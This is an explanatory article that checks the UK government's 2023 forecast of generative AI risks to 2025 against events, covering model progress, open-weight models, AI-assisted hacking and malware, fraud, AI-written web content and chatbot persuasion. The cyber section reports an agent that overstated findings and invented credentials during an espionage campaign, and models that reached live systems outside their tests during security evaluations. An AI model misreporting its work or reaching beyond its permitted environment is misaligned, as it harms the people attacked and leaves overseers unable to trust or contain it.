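# The UK government's 2023 forecast of generative AI risks to 2025, checked against events

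## What the report was, what it assumed about AI, and how it can be scored

The UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* is a six-page forecast of the harm that generative AI, meaning systems that create new text, images, audio, video or code, might do. It was published in late October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The report sorts the risks into three overlapping domains: digital (such as cyber-attacks and fraud), political and societal (such as the manipulation of populations) and physical (such as failures of infrastructure that relies on AI). It forecast that the digital risks would be the most likely and the most damaging, and that AI was more likely to amplify existing dangers than to create new ones. The forecast period has ended, and nobody appears to have published an item-by-item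 check of the report against events.

### The papers of October 2023

The report was Annex B to the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Officials wrote the discussion paper to inform the summit and stated that it did not represent government policy. The other annex, Annex A, by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), set out scenarios for AI to 2030.

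The report was unusual because it used intelligence material. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak spoke of the "highly unusual step" of publishing an assessment by the intelligence communities. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, described the report more modestly as "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments". The report lists research, expert insight and open sources alongside the intelligence, but it cites no individual source for any claim, so an outsider cannot tell which judgements rest on secret material and which on published work. It also excludes military uses of generative AI, so what armies have done with the technology does not count for or against its forecasts.

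Anyone checking the forecast today will probably read the web version, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which is labelled "Updated 28 April 2025". The forecast itself was not revised, which matters because a revision eighteen months in would have made it much less useful as a test. The wording matches the 2023 PDF, except that the web page adds written descriptions of the figures and prints the paragraph on cyber-attacks twice, presumably by accident. The label gives the date on which officials added a third annex, on scenarios for 2030, according to the UK government's log of changes.

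### Probabilities and possibilities

People attach different numbers to words like "probable", so Defence Intelligence developed a common scale in the early 2000s. Analysts across the UK government's intelligence community now use an updated version, the probability yardstick, which the report reproduces in a figure.

| Term | Probability | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
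| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open models overtake the leading commercial ones |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | The pace of development slows |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical risks rise as AI enters more physical systems |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Governments lack full insight into firms' progress |
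| Almost certain | 95–100% | Developers release larger, better language models |

A statement that uses one of these terms gives a probability, so events can be evidence against it. The report says generative AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", which means a 25–35% chance. It says open models are "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial ones, which means a 10–20% chance.

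Many of the report's most alarming sentences are claims about what is possible. It says that generative AI "can be used to" make cyber intrusions faster and larger in scale, and that by 2026 synthetic media, meaning content made by AI, "could comprise a large proportion of online content". Almost no outcome could refute these claims, since something that never happened might still have been possible. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) advises analysts to avoid similar wording, such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because it implies a judgement without making clear what it is.

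Even statements with a yardstick word can't always be tested. The report says the race to build the best models will "almost certainly intensify", but gives no measure of intensity. It also says there will "almost certainly be unanticipated risks", which any surprise would confirm. Excluding repeats, just under twenty statements in the report use a yardstick word, and perhaps a dozen of those are specific enough to score.

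Journalists immediately blurred the distinction between what AI could do and what it was likely to do. The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* said it was "likely" that AI would help create faster and larger cyber-attacks by 2025. On the yardstick, "likely" means 55–75%, but the government had written only "can be used to" and gave no probability. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* also used "likely", so anyone relying on either article would score a prediction the government did not make.

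The BBC also interviewed Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology, who thought the summit gave too much weight to future risks. She understood why technology companies would prefer that focus, because they stood to lose more from regulation of what they were already making. She thought better of the government's papers, which in her view toned down the fervour and showed a gap between the political and technical positions. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was also relieved to find a focus on known, near-term risks. The summit, by contrast, had been criticised for a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", according to the Institute for Government (2023).

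Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, raised a more basic doubt when he told the University of Oxford that extrapolation is so inexact that its results are often no better than random. He was arguing against speculating about the long term without data, so his objection applies much less to a forecast that looks about two years ahead. It still raises the question of how to tell whether the forecasters did better than chance.

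### When the forecast fell due, and how to mark it

The government never fixed a closing date for the forecast, which makes it harder to score. "By 2025" can mean by the end of 2024. Another sentence in the report refers to "the next 18 months", which runs to April 2025. The Independent reported a warning about risks "within two years", which is roughly the end of 2025. The drafters may not have had a single cut-off in mind, since the claim about synthetic media "by 2026" is in a list of risks that could appear "by 2025".

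The choice of deadline affects the scoring because a later one leaves more time for events to happen, including events the report predicted would not happen. An event in the autumn of 2025 could refute a claim under the last reading but would come too late to count under the other two, so scoring must account for each event's date.

Once there is a deadline and an outcome, the Brier score gives a mark. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time. With "unlikely" taken at the middle of its range, 30%, the two possible marks are:

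- the event does not happen: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09
- the event happens: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The score depends on which probability in the range is used. At 25%, it would be about 0.06 if the event did not happen and 0.56 if it did. At 35%, the scores would be about 0.12 and 0.42.

One bad score proves little about a forecaster, because events with a 30% chance do happen three times in ten. A better test is calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the events given a 30% chance come true, and likewise for other probabilities. The report can't be tested this way because it has only two claims rated "unlikely". If each had a 30% chance of coming true, the chance that neither did would be about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and if each had a 10% chance, it would be higher still. Even twelve independent claims at 30% would be a weak test, because anywhere from one to six of them would come true about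 95% of the time.

Most of the report's dozen claims depend on the same assumption, that models would keep improving, so a high score across them is closer to one success than to twelve. If progress had stalled in early 2024, the predictions of better models, better open models and more capable unskilled attackers could easily have failed together.

### Pace, size and the missing agents

That shared assumption was itself one of the predictions. The UK government thought it "unlikely" that the pace of development would slow, but some serious people disagreed with its reasoning. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath argued that the apparently new abilities of language models came from memory, skill with language and an ability to follow a few examples. On that view, just making the models larger was unlikely to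 enable them to reason.

The best official evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which Sunak announced in the same speech to test frontier models for the government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of work on more than 30 systems. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI cautions that results on controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world, where cost and integration are obstacles. Still, the steady doubling shows that progress had not slowed by the deadline, however the deadline is read, so the prediction's score of 0.09 stands.

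The report also described "higher performing, larger" language models as almost certain. Performance has clearly improved, but size is harder to confirm because the leading firms don't disclose it. When UK AISI studied how persuasiveness grows with scale, it had to use outside estimates for the proprietary models. The government called it "unclear" whether better models would lead to much better practical applications by 2025, so there is no prediction to score on that point.

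Size explains only part of AI's progress. UK AISI attributes much of the recent acceleration to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Agents became useful partly because developers trained reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step and keep track of their progress. Engineers also built better scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and break a job into pieces. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the best model in a minimal set-up.

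The report's largest gap on the technology is that it never mentions agents. The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, covers them at some length, so ignorance does not explain the omission. *Frontier AI* explains scaffolds, names AutoGPT as the best-known agent of late 2023, and observes that agents of the day "often get stuck in loops". It also lists better scaffolds among the cheap ways to make existing models more capable. Perhaps agents were left out of Annex B because they seemed too weak to matter within its period. If so, that judgement was wrong about the timing, and the omission bears directly on the report's assessment of automated hacking.

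### Private firms and open models

The report expected private companies to remain "key actors" in frontier research, with the researchers, money and computing power concentrated in their hands. Its own figures made this a safe prediction. In 2014 academic teams built 13 of the 20 notable AI systems counted, while in 2022 industry built 20 of 21 and the other was a collaboration. The claim was right, but it gets no score because it doesn't use a probability term from the yardstick.

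Open-weight models, which the report calls "open source", have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. The government expected these models to improve but gave them only a 10–20% chance of being more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, came closest to upsetting this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it. An earlier version, R1-Zero, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers therefore trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture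 of reasoning and other material, including writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

DeepSeek reported that R1 performed comparably on reasoning tasks to OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest commercial models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the claim in *On DeepSeek's r1*, pointed out that DeepSeek did not claim to match o1-pro, a version that costs far more to run. The research group Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to a summary in its *Open-weight models*.

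So the prediction held, though more narrowly than "highly unlikely" might suggest. R1 matched a leading model on one kind of task but did not surpass it. If the deadline was the end of 2024, R1 came too late to count. The commercial lead was clear again by September 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, by the widest margin in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI is not a neutral party, and the US commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", but other measurements show a similar result.

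UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models in 2025 at four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from an index of eight benchmarks in areas such as maths and coding, and the eight-month figure from tests of how long a task a model can complete. AISI suspects the figures differ because developers who trail the leaders tune their models to popular benchmarks, or because open models do worse on long tasks. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its own index and found an average gap of three months.

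The later figures do not show that the prediction held only because of lucky timing. In 2026, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured cyber skills separately and found the best open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On general capability, Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months in May 2026, while CAISI estimated that one leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. All of these estimates show a gap, though they differ on its size. If the prediction is read as a 15% probability, it scores 0.02.

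It was arguably less useful than a prediction of how soon an open model would match the best closed model of the day. That delay matters to anyone worried about misuse, because a closed model's safeguards hold back dangerous uses only until an open model can do the same things. Users can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The government warned that open models had security implications "especially for models which have the potential to allow malicious use", but it did not estimate the delay. On AISI's figures, the delay was well under a year.

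### What governments could see

The report also judged it "highly likely" that governments would lack full insight into private firms' progress. That term means a probability of 80–90%, which looks, if anything, too low, because full insight is so hard to achieve. In comments to the University of Oxford that week, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning there, complained of a technology governed by "a small number of opaque tech firms".

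Britain did get more access to those firms' models than the prediction might suggest. Sunak said the companies had already given the country privileged access, and UK AISI describes its own access as "priority". Its staff test some models before public release. But they often cannot fine-tune the models they test, and they do not always build special scaffolds to draw out what a model can do. UK AISI warns that its results may therefore understate how capable the systems are.

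## Cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse images

### Automated hacking

The UK government's main forecast about hacking put the chance that generative AI would "fully automate computer hacking by 2025" at 25–35%. The report said AI could already help with tailored phishing, but that experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection were much less mature. Agents, which the report never mentions, came close to overturning this forecast. Less than two years after the report, a group of spies had an agent do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies.

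Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company, which makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a coding agent, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

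Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It explored networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People picked the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take.

People spent little time on those decisions. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, which ended with the theft of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. On those figures, people accounted for at most about 14% of the working time and perhaps as little as 1%.

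The group had to check Claude's work because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". The approvals, by contrast, may have been a preference, since a spy agency may want to control its tools even when they could work alone.

The 80–90% figure deserves some caution because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and also used the episode to argue that defenders should adopt AI. Still, the campaign sent several requests per second at its peak, far too fast for a person typing instructions.

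Controlled tests also showed rapid progress, but not full automation. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on cyber tasks that UK AISI rates as apprentice level, which require less than a year's experience. By late 2025 the figure was 50%. That year the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

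Attacks with several stages were harder for models. One of UK AISI's simulated networks contains nine "flags", short pieces of text that mark an attacker's progress. The institute published results for the first three. Models increasingly managed the easiest, but their success rates on the other two remained low. These results may understate what a determined attacker could have achieved, because better scaffolding raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

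The word "fully" makes the prediction correct. If "computer hacking" means the whole activity, AI was nowhere near replacing the people who do it. If it means a single intrusion from start to finish, the espionage campaign still depended on human approval and checking. The campaign also came too late to count unless the deadline was the end of 2025. The prediction therefore scores 0.09.

But the same word made the forecast less useful, because the government gave no probability for hacking that was mostly automated by AI, which is what arrived in 2025. An organisation that loses its data is harmed about as much even if a person spent ten minutes approving the theft.

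### New malware

The UK government also wrote that criminals would be "less likely to successfully exploit generative AI to create novel malware". "Less likely" is not a term on the yardstick. The government's previous sentence rates other criminal uses of AI as "highly likely", so the comparison implies only a probability below 80–90%, which could be 70% or 5%. The forecast therefore can't be given a Brier score, but events can still be compared with what the government expected.

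In January 2025, Google published a study of how attackers had used its Gemini model. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries had tried it but had not found new techniques or vulnerabilities, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google's threat intelligence, later said the groups had used Gemini "mostly for productivity gains".

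By November the picture had changed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five families of malware with novel AI features:

| Malware | What the AI feature was for | Status | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Getting past security tools that themselves use AI | Seen in operations | Not named |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting the malware's own code to avoid detection | Experimental | Not named |
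| PROMPTLOCK | Writing parts of a ransomware attack as it runs | Experimental | Not named |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Generating commands to collect documents and system information | Seen in operations | APT28, a Russian state group |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching an infected computer for further secrets | Seen in operations | Not named |

The best-documented case is PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28 used against Ukraine. It was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model during a live operation. But APT28 works for a government, and the prediction was about criminals. The clearest hint of criminal involvement is that PROMPTFLUX's file names resemble those that financially motivated attackers use. The version of PROMPTFLUX that Google examined could not compromise a network or device.

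Google's list is also an imperfect test of the forecast. Most of these programs are new because they call on an AI model while they run, whereas the government was writing about criminals using AI to create malware. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in August 2025, has closer matches. In one, a UK-based seller used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200.

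Anthropic calls this "novel malware", which is fair if "novel" means new code. But in its technical analysis, the company describes established methods of encryption and evasion, and doesn't say how many copies the seller sold or whether anyone used them. In another case, a Russian-speaking developer had Claude write malware, and samples appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, which suggests the malware may already have been in use.

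So the forecast looks right for the end of 2024 and doubtful for the end of 2025. By then criminals had used AI to help make new malware, but there is little sign that they had made a new kind of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which reviewed the last quarter of 2025, still described the benefits to attackers, including in malware development, as productivity gains.

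### Attackers with little skill

The ransomware seller is better evidence for another of the UK government's predictions, that AI would "almost certainly" enable less sophisticated attackers to carry out "previously unattainable attacks". According to Anthropic, the seller appeared unable to write the encryption or the evasion features, or to fix faults in them, without Claude.

North Korean operatives with few skills also used Claude to get and keep jobs at foreign companies. North Korea has long placed IT workers in such jobs under false identities to earn money for the state, and the scheme used to depend on people with years of specialist training. Anthropic found operatives who seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English on their own, but who passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent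 with already having a job.

These cases show uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had. It is less clear that the attacks were "previously unattainable", because criminals with no programming ability could already rent or buy ransomware. AI let this criminal sell it, which is a real change but a smaller one than the government's phrase suggests. The evidence that the seller lacked skill is also indirect, since Anthropic inferred it from the seller's requests to Claude.

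In the same report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. The thefts potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and the criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and more than $500,000. Claude helped to break into networks, analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic argued that one person could now have the impact of a whole team, and did not describe this criminal as a novice.

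The market for ready-made tools was also growing. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found several products on criminal forums that combined help with phishing, malware and research into software flaws. Sellers offered subscriptions, with extra features at higher prices, as ordinary software companies do. The advertisements do not prove that the products worked, but they show that sellers were competing for unskilled customers.

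The prediction came true on any reasonable reading of "enable", and it scores about 0.001 if "almost certain" is taken as 97.5%. It was also very hard to get wrong, because the government did not say how many attackers would benefit or how much damage they would do. A few well-documented cases are therefore enough to confirm it. If the deadline was the end of 2024, even those cases are doubtful evidence, since the ransomware seller's known activity began in January 2025.

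### Fraud and abuse images

The prediction about crime in general was more ambitious. The UK government thought it "highly likely" that criminals' use of AI would "accelerate the frequency and sophistication" of ransomware, voice cloning, child sexual abuse images, impersonation, scams, fraud, and the theft of currency and data.

A single probability for eight items is hard to score. If the 80–90% applies to each item separately and the items are independent, the chance that all eight come true is about 27% (0.85⁸, using the midpoint of the range), which is "unlikely" on the yardstick. The true figure would be higher because the items are not fully independent, since a better model can help with several of them at once. The forecast does not specify whether one failure out of eight would make the prediction wrong. "Accelerate" is also a demanding test, since strictly a crime must grow faster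 than before, and do so because of AI.

Anthropic's cases show criminals using AI at many stages of fraud. One criminal used Claude to profile potential victims from stolen records of their computer use. Others used AI to run a shop for stolen card details, a chatbot for romance scams and services that create false identities. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that sellers on criminal forums also advertised deepfake tools for getting past identity checks at banks and other firms.

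None of this shows that AI made fraud more common. Showing that would require a baseline to compare the cases with, and even reliable yearly totals would leave the cause uncertain. Fraud can rise because more people pay online, and it can stay flat while AI spreads if criminals use AI to commit the same number of frauds with less effort or if banks get better at blocking them.

AI's effect on phishing is especially hard to measure. In its January 2024 forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that AI removes the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. A victim who receives a well-written message cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

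A yearly count of AI-made child sexual abuse images would measure AI's contribution much more directly than a fraud total could, because each image is itself proof that someone used AI. A rise in the count might still partly reflect better detection. Companies' reports on cybercrime cannot replace such a count, and none of the case studies in Anthropic's August report concerns these images.

The prediction therefore gets no score. Criminals clearly used AI to make some frauds more sophisticated, but that is only part of what the government forecast, and individual cases cannot show how fast any of the eight items grew.

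The UK government added that criminals were "highly likely" to adopt AI at the same rate as the general population. That forecast cannot practically be checked either, because surveys cannot reliably measure criminals' use of AI.

### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC's forecasts used the same probability scale and were more detailed. In January 2024, three months after the government's report, the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyber-attacks were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". It did not define "advanced", but gave generating advanced malware as an example. A year later, Google found that attackers had become more productive but had not gained novel techniques, which supports the forecast.

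The NCSC also estimated how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years. It expected the largest gains to be in phishing and similar deception by unskilled attackers, and it expected AI to help all groups sort through stolen data. It underestimated how much AI would help with "lateral movement" (spreading through a network after getting in), predicting minimal help for skilled attackers and none for novices. In the September 2025 espionage campaign, which fell within the two years, Claude did much of this work for a state-sponsored group.

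The NCSC contradicted itself on malware. It wrote in the text that any gains in making malware would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable, but in the accompanying table it predicted a moderate gain for novices. The case of the British ransomware seller is more consistent with the table than with the text.

In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The government had given the same probability, 25–35%, in 2023, but for a broader event. A simple attack without human help could, on one reading, have refuted the 2023 forecast, but it would not have counted against the NCSC's. The espionage campaign four months later closely matched the NCSC's description, with AI doing most of the work and skilled operators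 supervising.

### How 2026 tested the forecasts

Models soon became able to complete long attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the UK AI Security Institute had built. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

By the start of December, two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

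The NCSC's forecast was about real attacks, so success on a simulated network does not refute it, but that success makes 25–35% look low. It also suggests that the 2023 forecast was right partly because of when its deadline fell. Models that could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network arrived within a year of the latest possible deadline.

Models also got into real systems without an attacker directing them. In summer 2026, models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic reached live systems outside the tests while developers or testers were evaluating their security skills, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents show that AI can automate unsophisticated intrusions.

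Criminal use took longer to appear. In September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. He said this could happen because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

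Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, described the attacks as faster, larger, more persistent and cheaper. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

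That fits the UK government's view in 2023 that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. But the government also wrote, in a passage about the next 18 months, that AI would "increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats". The NCSC reported the marked rise in cyber-attacks 37 months after that forecast.

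## Disinformation, elections and public trust

The UK government's claims about politics were broader than its claims about hacking, and harder to test. It wrote that risks to political systems and societies would grow up to 2025, "becoming as significant as digital risks", but gave no probability. This prediction is hard to reconcile with its view that digital risks would be the most likely and most damaging over the same period. Perhaps it meant that political risks would become as significant only by the end of that period.

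Most of the forecast's other claims are about what is possible. Generative AI "can be used to" increase the scale, persuasiveness and frequency of disinformation. Synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and "risks eroding public trust in government". The remark that watermarking was "currently unreliable" describes the situation in 2023 and is not a prediction.

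Only one claim about politics uses a term from the probability yardstick. The UK government thought it "likely", a 55–75% chance, that political activists and people acting alone would use generative AI for ideological, political or personal ends. One activist using ChatGPT to draft a leaflet would confirm this. The claim scores 0.12 at the middle of the range, and a higher probability would have scored better.

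AI disinformation does political harm only if someone makes it, people see it, it changes what they believe, and that change affects their votes or their trust in institutions. Evidence for one step is weak evidence for the next, since even a million synthetic articles won't change people's beliefs if nobody reads them.

### How much of the web AI writes

By 2026, AI was writing a large share of new web pages but had written a small share of all pages online. Three groups estimated this by running samples of English-language pages through AI-text detectors. The firm Graphite tested 55,400 articles and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). A team from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University sampled new websites every month from August 2022 to May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet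 more uniform*. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* draws on almost half a million pages, and ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* gives Pew's results for July 2026.

| Researchers | What they measured | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New articles and lists, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half were mainly AI-written |
| Imperial, Internet Archive and Stanford | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% were wholly or partly AI-written |
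| Pew | Pages published since ChatGPT's launch, sampled in July 2026 | 35% showed signs of AI writing |
| Pew | Pages of any age, sampled in July 2026 | 10% showed significant signs of AI writing |

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Pew's two figures come from the same sample, and the lower one includes pages from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Both teams that reported 35% used detectors from the same company, Pangram, and would share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Graphite used Pangram too, along with two other tools.

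The share of new articles generated by AI also seems to have stopped growing. According to Graphite, it reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two years, but has stayed at around half since early 2025.

The government's claim about 2026 is therefore right for new text, but wrong for the web as a whole if 10% is not "a large proportion". None of these estimates covers images, audio or video, or accounts for how many people read each page. AI-written text is also not necessarily false or political. Pew found the most AI writing on commercial sites, and the Internet Archive study found that AI text was making the web more uniform and oddly cheerful, which would be surprising if propagandists were writing most of it.

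The 2026 date may come from a much bolder claim in *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the EU's police agency. It said experts expected as much as 90% of online content to be synthetic by 2026. The report's only source for this claim was Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. The UK government's main paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, cites the same book where it mentions that AI could produce a growing share of online content. The link is plausible but unproven, because the forecast itself cites no sources. It would explain why a list of risks for 2025 contains a date of 2026.

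If the drafters had Europol's 90% figure in mind, they were wise to replace it with "a large proportion". The Norwegian fact-checker Faktisk rated the figure "not verifiable" in May 2024, according to CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks. Two years later, no estimate for text was close to 90%.

### What reached people

AI-generated falsehoods did reach social media in large numbers. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation, found that 24% of the misinformation it identified on TikTok and 19% on YouTube was AI-generated. It described this as rapid growth in something that "barely existed a few years ago".

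Those percentages are shares of misinformation, so they do not show whether the total grew. Someone who would once have put a false caption on an old photograph may now generate a new picture, which raises AI's share without increasing the total. Science Feedback had not measured AI's share before, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Health, not politics, was the most common subject of AI-made misinformation on both platforms.

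Here too, AI mostly amplified an existing problem. Many of the political fakes repeated familiar stories. EDMO (2025), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, described videos from that autumn that targeted Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and others that attacked immigration. In one, supposed Polish soldiers claimed that the drones that entered Polish airspace in September were Ukrainian. Other people made fake footage of real events, such as the theft at the Louvre, or used AI to make frauds more convincing.

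Across the platforms that Science Feedback studied, only 16.5% of AI-made misinformation carried a visible label. Watermarking was supposed to help warn viewers. The maker of an AI model builds a hidden signal into everything the model produces, and software can later check for it. In 2023, the UK government doubted that this would be reliable, because users might find ways to escape detection. It also worried that watermarking might require new verification bodies involving the largest companies, which could give those companies more power.

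A label appears only if the model adds a signal, the signal survives editing, and the platform looks for it and tells the viewer. The rate of labelling can therefore be low even if watermarks work technically. Anyone running an open-weight model can also try to leave the watermark out. Whichever step failed most often, authentication was still not protecting most viewers in early 2026.

Britain's general election of July 2024 fell in the middle of the forecast period. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the vote (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). Television was the most common source of political information (54%), followed by social media (36%). Only 9% named AI chatbots, fewer than named newspapers or radio.

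The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the survey, has publicised a higher figure from it. About 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look into political issues before the election. This figure comes from a question about how people used chatbots. The answer they chose covered "UK current affairs or political issues" in general, which may be why more people chose it than reported using chatbots in the question about sources. On either figure, millions of voters were already using chatbots for political information, though mostly because they had looked for it and not because a campaign had targeted them.

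### Whether AI changes minds

In 2023 the government wrote that AI had "already been shown capable of persuading humans on political issues". The best evidence since then comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments led by the UK AI Security Institute with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for, and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

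Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. A 200-word message from the same model changed opinions by roughly seven points, less than conversation did.

The government had warned about "hyper-targeted content", but giving the model personal information, such as a person's age, party and existing opinions, added less than half a point. Facts, or claims that looked like facts, mattered much more. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to a person's moral values were less persuasive than those given only the general instruction.

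The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the best predicted effect. This method raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about six points to about nine, level with a far larger version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need the best model. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power to build a model would add only 1.6 points.

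The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one test, the researchers told a model to make things up, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Models became more persuasive by making more claims, and those that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong.

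By June 2026, there was evidence that AI could out-persuade expert debaters in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest, and competitive debaters who included four world champions. The paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public. Those reports are evidence that campaigners thought the technology worth using, but they do not show that it won votes.

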